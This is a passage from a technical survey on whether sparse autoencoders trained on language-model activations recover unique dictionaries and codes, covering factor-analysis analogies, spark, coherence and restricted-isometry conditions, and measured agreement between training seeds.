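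Evidence that D contains many zeros would weaken the case for a large dictionary. If every neuron were pure, meaning that it depended on exactly one feature, each row of D would have one nonzero entry. D could then have at most d nonzero columns and would not be overcomplete. The anchor condition of Moran and colleagues requires two pure variables for every factor, so the 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied could anchor at most 256 features, far fewer than the 4,096 in their main dictionary.

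One could instead treat the neurons themselves as the features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. These vectors form a dictionary that comes with the network, and the activations are its codes. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's dictionary is overcomplete, with 3,072 vectors in a 768-dimensional space, but it has no rotation problem because the nonlinearity fixes the codes. However, the dictionary describes only what one layer adds to the stream, and another training run of the language model could produce different neurons.

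It is less clear how sparse these codes are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of a Qwen model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, so the larger models were sparser by this measure. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, which leaves a researcher more active neurons to explain on each token.

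### Treating tokens as the variables

Since an autoencoder puts its zeros in the codes, the closer analogy with sparse factor analysis comes from transposing the data. If the columns of X are the activation vectors of n tokens with the offset removed, then

X ≈ DZ becomes Xᵀ ≈ ZᵀDᵀ.

Each token now corresponds to a test, and each of the d coordinates to a student. Zᵀ is the loading matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each token depends on each atom, and the atoms' entries are the factor values. Sparse loadings now mean sparse codes, as we want. The coordinates no longer need to mean anything, just as a factor analyst does not need to know the students' names.

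If the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to each other, then DᵀD = I. With exact reconstruction, the inner products between tokens are

XᵀX = ZᵀDᵀDZ = ZᵀZ.

ZᵀZ has the same form as ΛΛᵀ with Λ = Zᵀ, so it determines the codes only up to a rotation. Gupte and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in terms of the dictionary. Replacing D by DQ and z by Qᵀz, where Q is orthogonal, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but can spread information from one feature over many.

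They suggest this may explain one of their results. They trained Pythia-160M for five generations on text produced by its predecessor, then fine-tuned the original autoencoders on the new models. Reconstruction largely recovered. Classifiers that used all the features recovered too, but those that used only the best one, two or five features still performed worse than controls trained on real text. A rotation of the codes would have this effect, but so could other changes to the features.

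For orthonormal atoms, the rotation criteria of factor analysis apply directly. If every token uses only one atom, minimizing the L1 norm of the codes recovers the atoms up to a signed permutation, by Liu and colleagues' theorem on perfect simple structure. When tokens use several atoms, different rotations can tie for the smallest L1 norm, as in the earlier example with four mixed and pure variables.

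The counting rule is also easy to satisfy with millions of tokens, since it now requires each atom to be active on at least three tokens, any two atoms between them on at least five, and so on. An anchor is now a token on which only one atom is active. If every atom has an anchor and the codes cannot be negative, the anchors alone fix the rotation. Any allowed rotation must send each axis to a vector without negative entries, and these vectors must stay perpendicular, so no two of them can have a nonzero entry in the same place, which means the rotation can only reorder the axes.

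The analogy with factor analysis fails when the number of atoms m exceeds the dimension d, because at most d atoms can be mutually perpendicular. The matrix of inner products between atoms, DᵀD, has rank at most d, so if the atoms have length one, its squared entries must sum to at least m²/d. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between two different atoms is therefore at least about 0.033. This is small for any one pair, but if 64 features are active with equal strength and their overlaps have random signs, the other 63 together typically change the projection onto any one of them by about a quarter of its size.

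Oblique rotation doesn't help either. It allows factors to correlate but assumes that none is an exact combination of the others, which is never true with more than d atoms.

### Ambiguity that no rotation describes

With the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the ambiguity that replaces rotation comes from codes that D maps to zero. The first two atoms add up to the third, so D maps the code (1, 1, −1) to zero, and adding any multiple of it to another code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The activation vector (1, 1) therefore has several codes, even if codes cannot be negative.

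The codes that D sends to zero make up its null space, which has at least m − d dimensions. For 4,096 atoms and 768 dimensions, that is at least 3,328. A rotation applies the same transformation to every input, so once we find it, we can translate all the codes from one run to another. A shift in the null space can be different for every token, so no single matrix undoes it. The shift also leaves the dictionary unchanged, so we could not detect it by comparing dictionaries.

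Requiring sparse codes rules out most of these shifts. If two different codes with 64 active features each give the same reconstruction, their difference lies in the null space of D and has at most 128 nonzero entries. In a randomly chosen dictionary with 768 dimensions, no such difference exists, because any 128 atoms are linearly independent. But trained dictionaries are not random, and autoencoders tolerate some error, so uniqueness can fail even when D maps the difference only close to zero. In their work on identifiable autoencoders, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary for which every continuous sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally accurately but activates different features on some inputs.

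### Structured reconstruction error

In the factor model, we can attribute all covariance between two tests to the factors because each test has its own independent noise. An autoencoder has a reconstruction error instead of a noise term, and we have several reasons to doubt that this error is independent across activation dimensions.

Whether errors are uncorrelated depends on the coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have independent errors with variances 1 and 3. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 2 and the errors have a covariance of 1 in absolute value. Only noise with the same variance in every direction stays uncorrelated under all rotations. Because the residual stream's coordinates can be rotated freely, requiring equal variance in every direction is the only version of the condition that makes sense there.

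Even that version would not be enough for an overcomplete dictionary. With fewer factors than variables, some directions contain only noise, and we can determine the noise variance from them. A dictionary that spans the whole space leaves no such direction. We could then attribute part of the variance to either noise or the atoms without changing the covariance matrix.

The training objective also ties the error to the features. Under the L1 loss, if z is the best code for an input, the error e = x − x̂ satisfies

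dⱼᵀe = λ/2

for every active atom dⱼ. Each active feature falls short by an amount that depends on the penalty, so the error tells us something about which features are active. In the factor model, noise is independent of the factors. TopK avoids this shrinkage but has a problem of its own. If an input really contained 70 features and k were 64, the remaining six would end up in the error, which would then point along meaningful directions and would be similar for similar inputs. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues which found that the error contains structure, called "dark matter".

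A factor analyst who found correlated noise would suspect a missing factor and add one. In a sparse autoencoder, the same response leads to a larger dictionary, but no equation determines when to stop. The researcher's choice of m, k or λ partly determines how much of the activation counts as features and how much as error.

### Features that depend on each other

Unlike the factors of the basic factor model, autoencoder features are far from Gaussian, which helps to fix the rotation. They are also usually nonnegative, which rules out sign flips but means that a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two atoms, d and −d. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain such opposing pairs. The two atoms cancel, so adding the same amount to both activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged, which adds another direction to the null space. Opposing features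 are also dependent if one is active only when the other is inactive.

Hierarchies do more damage. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in larger dictionaries into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Suppose that a network represents base64 by a direction p and the fact that it encodes ASCII by a perpendicular direction c. Ordinary base64 has the activation vector p, and ASCII in base64 has p + c. There are at least two dictionaries that reconstruct both exactly:

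| Dictionary | Code for ordinary base64 | Code for ASCII in base64 | L1 norm of the second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the dictionary in the second row, in which the base64 feature does not activate on some base64 text. TopK with k = 1 would also favor that dictionary. The objective favors the wrong dictionary rather than scoring the two equally, so two runs could learn the same dictionary and both miss the hierarchy.

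*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general condition that implies this and holds at any local optimum of the L1 loss with nonnegative codes. For each input on which feature 1 is off, the condition uses feature 2's activation minus its average over the whole data set, divided by the absolute value of the lowest value this difference takes on any input. Minus the cosine between the two features' atoms must lie between the smallest and largest of the resulting numbers. If feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, it is off on all of these inputs, so every number is −1. The cosine must then be 1, which means the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a distinct feature that is active only when another is.

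The same condition allows other kinds of dependence. Two strongly correlated features can satisfy it, as long as each still takes values near the extremes of its range when the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as mammals and fish, satisfy it if their atoms are perpendicular or if at least half of all tokens belong to none of the categories. An autoencoder therefore does not need the independence that the ICA theorems assume. But these are conditions for a dictionary to be stable under small changes, and a dictionary that meets them may not be the only stable one.

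Whether the conditions hold also depends on the text. Dorrell found that real autoencoders satisfied them on their training data, but violated them more as the data became less similar to it. A dictionary that is optimal for one collection of text may therefore not be optimal for another, even for the same language model.

The verdicts for the individual conditions are as follows.

| Condition in factor analysis | Analogue for a sparse autoencoder | Verdict |
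|---|---|---|
| At most 729 factors (Ledermann) or 383 (3579 rule) for d = 768 | Number of atoms, often 4,096 or more | Fails, so covariances alone are not enough |
| Zeros in the loadings, with residual-stream coordinates as variables | Atoms with few nonzero coordinates | Fails, because the coordinates are largely arbitrary |
| Zeros in the loadings, with neurons as variables | Neurons that each take part in few features | Plausible, but pure neurons leave no room for an overcomplete dictionary |
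| Zeros in the loadings, with tokens as variables | Sparse codes | Carries over for orthonormal atoms, but not when m exceeds d |
| Rotation as the only remaining ambiguity | One transformation that relates the codes of two runs | Fails when m exceeds d, because each input can have its own shift in the null space |
| Independent noise in each variable | Reconstruction error without structure | Fails |
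| Independent factors | Features that can turn on and off separately | Partly carries over, but hierarchies violate it |

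## When an overcomplete dictionary and its codes are unique

If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, an activation vector generally has infinitely many codes, but most of them use many atoms. Limiting the number of active features can leave only one possible code. Whether the code is unique depends on the atoms and, if the dictionary is also unknown, on which features occur together in the data.

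### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the number of atoms in its smallest linearly dependent set. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have spark 3, because no two of them are parallel but all three are linearly dependent.

If two different codes z and z′, each with at most k active features, have the same reconstruction, then z − z′ is a nonzero vector in the null space of D with at most 2k nonzero entries. No such vector exists when the spark of D is above 2k, so no two k-sparse codes have the same reconstruction.

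Song and colleagues show that the converse also holds. If 2k or fewer atoms are dependent, we can split the coefficients of that dependency between two codes, with at most k in each, and reverse the signs in one of them. Both codes are then k-sparse and give the same reconstruction. The three atoms above are an example with k = 2.

If codes cannot be negative, they can be unique even when the spark is too low to pass the test. For example, an atom d and its opposite −d are dependent, so the spark is 2 and the test fails even for k = 1. But a positive multiple of d never equals a positive multiple of −d, so a nonnegative code with one active feature is still unique. With k = 2, the code is no longer unique because the two atoms can partly cancel.

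Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M with d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40, so the spark would have to exceed 80. In a generic dictionary of this size, any 768 atoms are independent, so the spark is 769, which is enough for up to 384 active features. A trained dictionary isn't generic, though. Three atoms in one plane would lower its spark to 3, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to check.

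### Uniqueness when reconstruction is not exact

Spark distinguishes only between dependent and independent atoms. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.99 are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the reconstruction by only 0.14 and the code by 1.41. If an autoencoder's reconstruction error is 0.14, that error cannot determine which of the two codes is correct.

Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is easy to compute, since 4,096 atoms form only 8.4 million pairs. For any 2k atoms, the matrix of inner products has ones on the diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. The atoms are therefore independent, with some margin, if

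μ(2k − 1) < 1.

However, coherence cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square cosine, so the earlier limit on that average gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions the bound is 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most k = 15 active features, even for the best possible dictionary. In a random dictionary the largest cosine would be about 0.19, and the guarantee would cover only two or three. Codes with 40 active features may still be unique, because the coherence test assumes that all overlaps are as large as the largest one and add up in the worst way. Many dictionaries fail the test even though their codes are unique.

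*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a weaker condition for uniqueness, μ(k − 1) < 1, which would allow up to 31 active features. But this condition does not guarantee uniqueness. The three atoms in the plane, scaled to length one, have μ = 0.71, so they satisfy it for k = 2, but their codes are not unique.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) limits near-dependence more directly. It requires that

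(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so that the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. To compare two k-sparse codes, we need this for vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries. If both codes reconstruct x with an error of at most ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, and the codes therefore differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). A small error then leaves only a small ambiguity.

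For a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, ‖Dz‖² lies between about 0.46 and 1.75 times ‖z‖², so the codes could differ by about 3ε. But RIP has to hold for all 10¹⁷⁰ sets, and the standard probability bound for random matrices is too weak to guarantee that it does.

### When the dictionary is also unknown

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) extends an earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein on when sparse data determine both the dictionary and the codes. In both theorems, the solution is unique up to the order of the atoms and a nonzero scale for each. If the atoms have length one, the only remaining ambiguity is a signed permutation.

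The proofs first match subspaces and then intersect them. Suppose each input uses k = 2 atoms from a dictionary of six in four dimensions, and any four atoms are linearly independent. Atoms 1 and 2 span a plane that contains every input using only those two atoms. Now suppose a second six-atom dictionary also reproduces the data with two atoms per input. It has 15 pairs of atoms, so among 30 inputs in the plane, at least two must use the same pair. If no two of the inputs are parallel, that pair spans the same plane. The same argument applies to every plane spanned by two original atoms, so the second dictionary must contain a matching pair for each.

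The plane of atoms 1 and 2 and the plane of atoms 1 and 3 meet only in the line along atom 1, so the matching planes in the other dictionary meet in the same line. If every four atoms of that dictionary are also independent, two of its planes can meet in a line only if their pairs share an atom. The shared atom must then lie along atom 1. This argument would fail in three dimensions, because any two different planes there meet in a line. For example, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 would meet the plane of atoms 3 and 4 in a line that generally contains no atom.

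The proof needs many inputs for every possible support because the other dictionary could use a different set of atoms for each input. With enough inputs, at least k of them must share a set. The table gives the numbers for m = 4,096 and k = 40, when there are about 3.2 × 10⁹⁶ supports.

| Theorem | Condition on the true dictionary | Condition on the alternative | Sufficient number of samples | For m = 4,096 and k = 40 |
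|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | Spark above 2k | Spark above 2k, and equally regular codes | (k + 1) per support | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for all dictionaries | Spark above 2k | k-sparse codes | k times the number of supports, per support | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | Spark above 2k | k-sparse codes | (k + 1) per support | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |

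Hillar and Sommer improve on the earlier theorem by assuming much less about the alternative dictionary. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein required the alternative to have a high spark and to cover every support with enough well-spread codes. Hillar and Sommer prove that any alternative with k-sparse codes must have the same spark as the true dictionary. This matters for autoencoders because we can't check the conditions for every dictionary that training might have found.

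Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens, about 10⁸⁹ times too few for even the smaller requirement. However, these sample sizes are sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. For k = 1, the general formula gives m² samples, while Hillar and Sommer show that m are enough, one for each atom.

Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, found that far fewer samples are needed when the dictionary has r independent atoms, where r is at most d. If the samples are well spread, a number on the order of r³/(r − k)² is enough. For r = 768 and k = 40, this is about 850 times an unspecified constant. They use the r subspaces spanned by all atoms but one, instead of matching every subspace spanned by k atoms. A sample with r − k zeros lies in r − k of these subspaces, so each sample provides information about many of them. This approach doesn't carry over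 to an overcomplete dictionary, where all atoms but one generally still span the whole space.

They also show that the "well spread" condition cannot be dropped. Their counterexample has nine points in three dimensions, three on each of three planes, and two different dictionaries of three atoms can both represent all nine with two atoms per point. This disproved a published theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki. Such coincidences have probability zero if the points are random, which is why results for random codes can require much less data. Cohen and Gillis cite algorithms by Arora, Ge and Moitra and by Agarwal and colleagues that provably learn overcomplete dictionaries from a polynomial number of samples. These algorithms require random codes with fewer active features than roughly the square root of the dimension, or in some cases the fourth root. For dimension 768, the square root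 is about 28, so the guarantees may not apply at k = 40, but the theorems leave out constants, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

### The round-trip condition

Song and colleagues apply Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK autoencoders. Two runs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if their codes are exactly k-sparse, their reconstruction error is zero on data that include the necessary samples, and their dictionaries have spark above 2k. TopK guarantees the sparsity. To obtain the spark condition, Song and colleagues introduce the round-trip property: decoding any k-sparse code z and encoding the result returns z. If E is the encoder, this means E(Dz) = z. Two codes with the same reconstruction must then be equal, since

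z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′.

They argue that training encourages this property, E(Dz) = z. Zero reconstruction error implies it for codes that the encoder produces on the data, because if z = E(x) and Dz = x, then E(Dz) = E(x) = z. But the proof requires it for every k-sparse code, and no standard TopK encoder can achieve that when m > d and k is at least 2. Such an encoder multiplies Dz by a matrix W and keeps the k largest entries. To return every code exactly, W would have to map each atom to a vector with 1 in that atom's entry and 0 in the entry of any atom that might be active with it. Since any two atoms might be active together, WD would have to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. This is impossible because WD has rank at most d.

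Generic dictionaries have a high spark without the round-trip property, so this gap does not invalidate the argument. Real activations pose a larger problem because the theorem requires zero error. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, a TopK autoencoder had a squared error of about 0.17 on Pythia activations scaled to length one. The theorem also does not bound how much two dictionaries can differ when the error is small but not zero.

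### One active feature at a time

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, assume that true features exist and ask whether the true dictionary minimizes the autoencoder's loss. Their features are independent and nonnegative, and each is zero with probability S. The autoencoder uses the transpose of its decoder as its encoder and has no biases or sparsity penalty. They prove that, as S approaches 1, the true dictionary minimizes the loss if the autoencoder has at least as many atoms as there are features. They conclude that it is the only minimizer, apart from reordering, if the numbers are equal.

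As S approaches 1, almost every nonzero input has exactly one active feature. Each input then points along one atom, so recovering the dictionary is much easier than when atoms are mixed. For 99% of nonzero inputs to have exactly one active feature, features would have to be so rare that about 98% of all inputs had none. With 4,096 features and an average of 40 active, the probability that an input has exactly one active feature is around 10⁻¹⁶.

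To recover the code for ReLU, Cui and colleagues assume that no two atoms have a positive cosine, but a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 such directions. Uniqueness also fails once m is at least 2d, because a ReLU autoencoder can then use the coordinate directions and their opposites as atoms and set any remaining atoms to zero. One atom represents each coordinate's positive part and the opposite atom represents its negative part, so the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly, whatever the true features are. The theorem therefore can't hold for ReLU at these sizes. It is more plausible for TopK with k = 1, since a single atom then has to reproduce each feature.

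Cui and colleagues also argue that extreme sparsity is necessary, but their example does not establish this. Its atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first two features are active, giving the activation vector (1, 1). The vector's inner products with the atoms are 1, 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into the correct code, (1, 1, 0). TopK with k = 1 fails, but only because it can never select two features.

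*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to models with separate encoders and decoders. Its framework also covers transcoders, which predict one layer from another, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers or models at once. When features are extremely sparse, the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the errors for each feature when it is active alone. To leading order, the loss is therefore minimized if and only if the model perfectly reconstructs every feature in isolation.

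This gives a simple description of the optimum, but an autoencoder can reconstruct a feature without finding it. For example, the ReLU autoencoder with coordinate atoms satisfies the condition but finds no true feature. Real activations also violate the assumption of isolated features. With 40 features active on each input, the approximation neglects the terms that matter.

### An unknown number of features

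The uniqueness results above compare dictionaries of the same size, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow the alternative to have any number of atoms. Besides reordering and rescaling, they allow it to split a feature into several atoms, as long as some nonnegative combination of those atoms points almost exactly in the original direction. They prove that the smallest dictionary is then almost unique under these conditions:

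- Each input has a bounded number of active features, and their strengths are not negligible on average.
- The cosine between any two atoms is close to zero.
- On the inputs where one feature is active, any other feature is active on a share much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

The proof relies on rare overlaps making the matrix of codes approximately invertible. Intuitively, if we average the inputs that contain a certain feature, that feature adds up, while the others appear too rarely to contribute much. In a simulation of 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as the overlap approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

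For 4,096 features, the limit is 1.6%. If 40 features were active at random on each input, any one of them would appear on about 1% of another's inputs, somewhat below the limit. Real features are less evenly distributed. In the Pythia autoencoders of Song and colleagues, which had 16,384 atoms and so a limit of 0.8%, 33 features were active on at least 2.7% of tokens. A feature this common must also appear on about that share of some other feature's tokens. Hierarchies violate the condition completely. For example, the general base64 feature is active on every input that contains ASCII text in base64.

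The theorem also requires the alternative dictionary to meet the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out a dictionary that fits the data equally well but whose atoms often occur together.

### A stable dictionary with ambiguous codes

Even if every run found the same dictionary, the codes could differ. In the theorem by Nelson and colleagues mentioned earlier, all atoms of the dictionary lie in a single k-dimensional subspace. For k = 2, the atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with the last two scaled to length one. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, and it is also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes use two features with positive coefficients and give the same reconstruction.

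Two autoencoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct the same input equally well while activating different features. In factor analysis, factor values also remain uncertain after the loadings are known, but because of noise rather than having more atoms than input dimensions.

The theorem shows that such a dictionary exists, but it doesn't show that training finds one. With k = 40, all of the dictionary's atoms would lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, so it would reconstruct most language-model activations badly. The theorem does show that comparing dictionaries is not enough, and that we also need a condition on atoms that are active together.

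### Checking only the supports that occur

Ordinary RIP is impractical because it covers every combination of atoms, including those that never occur. Nelson and colleagues' approximate restricted isometry property covers only the observed ones. For any two supports that appear in the data, the dictionary must roughly preserve the lengths of codes whose nonzero entries lie in their union. Atoms that never appear in the same union can be nearly parallel without violating the condition. But the guarantee applies only to the data distribution on which we check it.

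The theorem applies to two autoencoders that satisfy this property and have low reconstruction error. It also assumes that each atom is the only one shared by some pair of observed supports, and that the codes on each support vary in all k directions. The two dictionaries and their codes then nearly agree up to a signed permutation, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

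The proof adapts the argument about intersecting planes to allow for approximate reconstruction. A support S in one autoencoder defines a k-dimensional subspace. If k sufficiently varied inputs on S also share a support T in the other autoencoder, and both autoencoders reconstruct those inputs well, the subspaces defined by S and T must be close. For each atom i, we choose two supports that overlap only in i. The matching supports in the other autoencoder also overlap in exactly one atom, which must point in nearly the same direction as i. Once the atoms match, approximate RIP implies that the codes match as well.

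After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalized the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found a gap. The original assumption required k varied inputs on S but did not ensure that those inputs shared a support in the other autoencoder. The repaired assumption requires the codes on each support to fill a region of positive volume. However the other autoencoder divides that region among its own supports, at least one part contains k varied codes.

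This result doesn't assume that true features exist, so it suits language models better than the theorems of Cui, Tang and Chen. Its condition on overlapping supports applies to the learned features, not the true ones. A feature that is active only when another is active can never be the only feature two supports share. But Dorrell's argument implies that an optimal dictionary under the L1 penalty has no such features. Two runs could therefore satisfy the condition and agree on a dictionary that misses the hierarchy.

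The most serious obstacle is the error bound. Let ζ measure how varied the k codes are, as the smallest singular value of the matrix they form. In the most favorable case, the codes are perpendicular with length one, so ζ = 1, and the dictionary preserves lengths perfectly, so δ = 0. The theorem then requires

ε ≤ ζ / (24√k),

which for k = 40 is 0.0066 of an activation's length, or a squared error of about 0.00004. The reported squared error of 0.17 is almost 4,000 times larger. The value of ζ that the proof can guarantee is also far below 1. With δ = 0 and activations of length one, it is less than 10⁻³¹. So the theorem tells us what happens as the error approaches zero, but it doesn't guarantee agreement between the autoencoders that researchers train today.

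It is also difficult to confirm that a dictionary satisfies approximate RIP. Nelson and colleagues take the atoms with the 2k largest entries in the encoder's output before sparsification, compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between them, and average the eigenvalues' squared distances from 1. Their TopK autoencoder on Pythia scored 0.18, compared with an expected 0.10 for random atoms. But a zero eigenvalue, which means the atoms are linearly dependent, adds only 0.0125 to an average over 80 eigenvalues. A low score therefore suggests that atoms usually overlap little, but can't establish the property the theorem needs.

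### Whether training reaches the unique solution

Even when the optimum is unique, training may not find it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, two atoms and TopK with k = 1. If atom 1 responds more strongly than atom 2 to both features, atom 2 is never active and receives no gradient. Atom 1 can then at best represent a weighted average of the two features. If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the squared error is half of their squared length, even though two atoms could represent them perfectly. A small change in the weights doesn't alter which atom responds more strongly, so gradient descent stays at this local minimum. Tang and colleagues use this to explain why reinitializing inactive atoms during training can help.

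Chen and colleagues prove that a particular training method recovers the features. The method fixes each atom's encoder bias at a negative value, so an atom responds only to inputs that align well with it. The proof assumes that the true atoms are random Gaussian vectors, and the conditions on sparsity and co-occurrence still apply. If the autoencoder is wide enough, some atoms start out partly aligned with a particular feature, and training strengthens this alignment. After a bounded number of steps, every feature has at least one atom that points almost exactly in its direction.

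The necessary width grows exponentially with the number of active features if they are equally strong. When each atom responds to 1% of inputs, the theorem requires roughly a million atoms per feature for three active features, and 10⁸⁰ for forty. In simulations, Chen and colleagues needed at most three per feature. They attribute the difference to a simplification in the proof, which treats each atom as if it trained independently. In real training, once one atom has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it. The theorem doesn't constrain what the surplus atoms represent, so the dictionaries from two runs could each contain every true feature and still be mostly different.

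The encoder can also prevent two runs from agreeing. The uniqueness theorems for a known dictionary assume that we find the sparse code with the best fit, which can require a search over many combinations of atoms. A standard autoencoder computes its code in a single step. On synthetic data from a random dictionary, Nelson and colleagues replaced this step with five rounds of correction, which raised the overlap between the supports of two runs from 0.49 to almost 1. The one-step encoder had therefore missed a solution that could be found. On Pythia activations, the same change improved reconstruction but made the runs agree less.

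## How far separately trained autoencoders agree, and what added constraints change

Two runs list their features in unrelated orders, so any measure of their agreement depends on how the features are paired and how similar a pair must be to count as a match.

### Measuring agreement

The usual rule pairs each atom with exactly one atom from the other run and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. If all atoms have length one, the mean similarity of the pairs is

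max over π of (1/m) Σⱼ dⱼᵀd′_π(j),

where π ranges over all pairings of the m atoms. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing efficiently. Song and colleagues call the result a mean correlation coefficient, Nelson and colleagues call it dictionary cosine similarity, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, call it stability. A cheaper rule pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several atoms then share a neighbour. The choice makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978.

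The mean cosine similarity between matched atoms is 0.5 if half the atoms match exactly and the rest are perpendicular to their partners, but also if every atom is 60 degrees from its partner. Fel and colleagues measured a mean of about 0.5 for TopK autoencoders on the vision model DINOv2 and assumed, as a first approximation, that half the features had reappeared and half were new. Paulo and Belrose looked at the whole distribution on Pythia-160M and found two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so they report the fraction of features that are shared instead of a mean. They match the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

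Some similarity arises by chance, which *PhysSAE* (2026) estimates by matching two random dictionaries of the same size. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, a random atom's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.13, so chance hardly matters at that size, but it matters a great deal in small simulations. Song and colleagues ran an experiment with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, where two random dictionaries would have a mean similarity of roughly 0.6. The standard ReLU autoencoder's atoms had a mean similarity of 0.63 to the true features, hardly better than chance, while the TopK autoencoder's had 0.97.

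Two autoencoders can have matching dictionaries but different codes, so the codes must be compared separately. Nelson and colleagues pair the atoms of the two dictionaries and then, for each input, divide the number of features active in both runs by the number active in at least one. If each run has 40 active features and 23 are shared, this support overlap is 23/57, or 0.40. With 31 shared, it is 31/49, or 0.63. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead correlate the activations of paired features across inputs.

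Two features can also look alike without having the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing this separately by removing each paired feature's contribution and comparing the effects on the network's output. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Tucker's coefficient and the 0.7 cutoff

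Factor analysts face the same question when they want to know whether two samples of students produce the same factor. For two columns of loadings a and b, they compute

Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of the two columns. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948, and it was later named after Ledyard Tucker, who popularized it. A common guideline is that values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and that two factors can be treated as the same only if the value is about 0.95 or higher.

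Paulo and Belrose use a much more lenient cutoff of 0.7. This corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only 49% of an atom's squared length lies along its partner, compared with 90% at a cutoff of 0.95. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. In the earlier base64 example, one dictionary had an atom c for ASCII text and the other had (p + c)/√2 for ASCII text in base64. These atoms also have a cosine of 0.71, so they would match even though only one of the dictionaries separates ASCII from base64.

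The lower cutoff is partly justified, because high values are easier to reach with a handful of tests than with 768 dimensions. For the six school subjects, the "general" factor before rotation and the "verbal" factor after it have a congruence of 0.84, largely because all their loadings are positive. A cosine of 0.7 between two atoms of a language-model dictionary is far beyond chance, but the atoms may still represent different things.

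Song and colleagues checked this by having a language model compare automatically written descriptions of paired features. On a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. The top group is too wide to show whether 0.7 is enough. In one example from Paulo and Belrose, two paired features with an alignment of 0.75 both responded to percent signs. In another, with an alignment of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation.

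### Why published figures differ

Published figures for TopK autoencoders range from discouraging to fairly good:

| Source | Activations | Atoms | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, output of an MLP block | 32,768 | 42% of features shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean similarity 0.80 |
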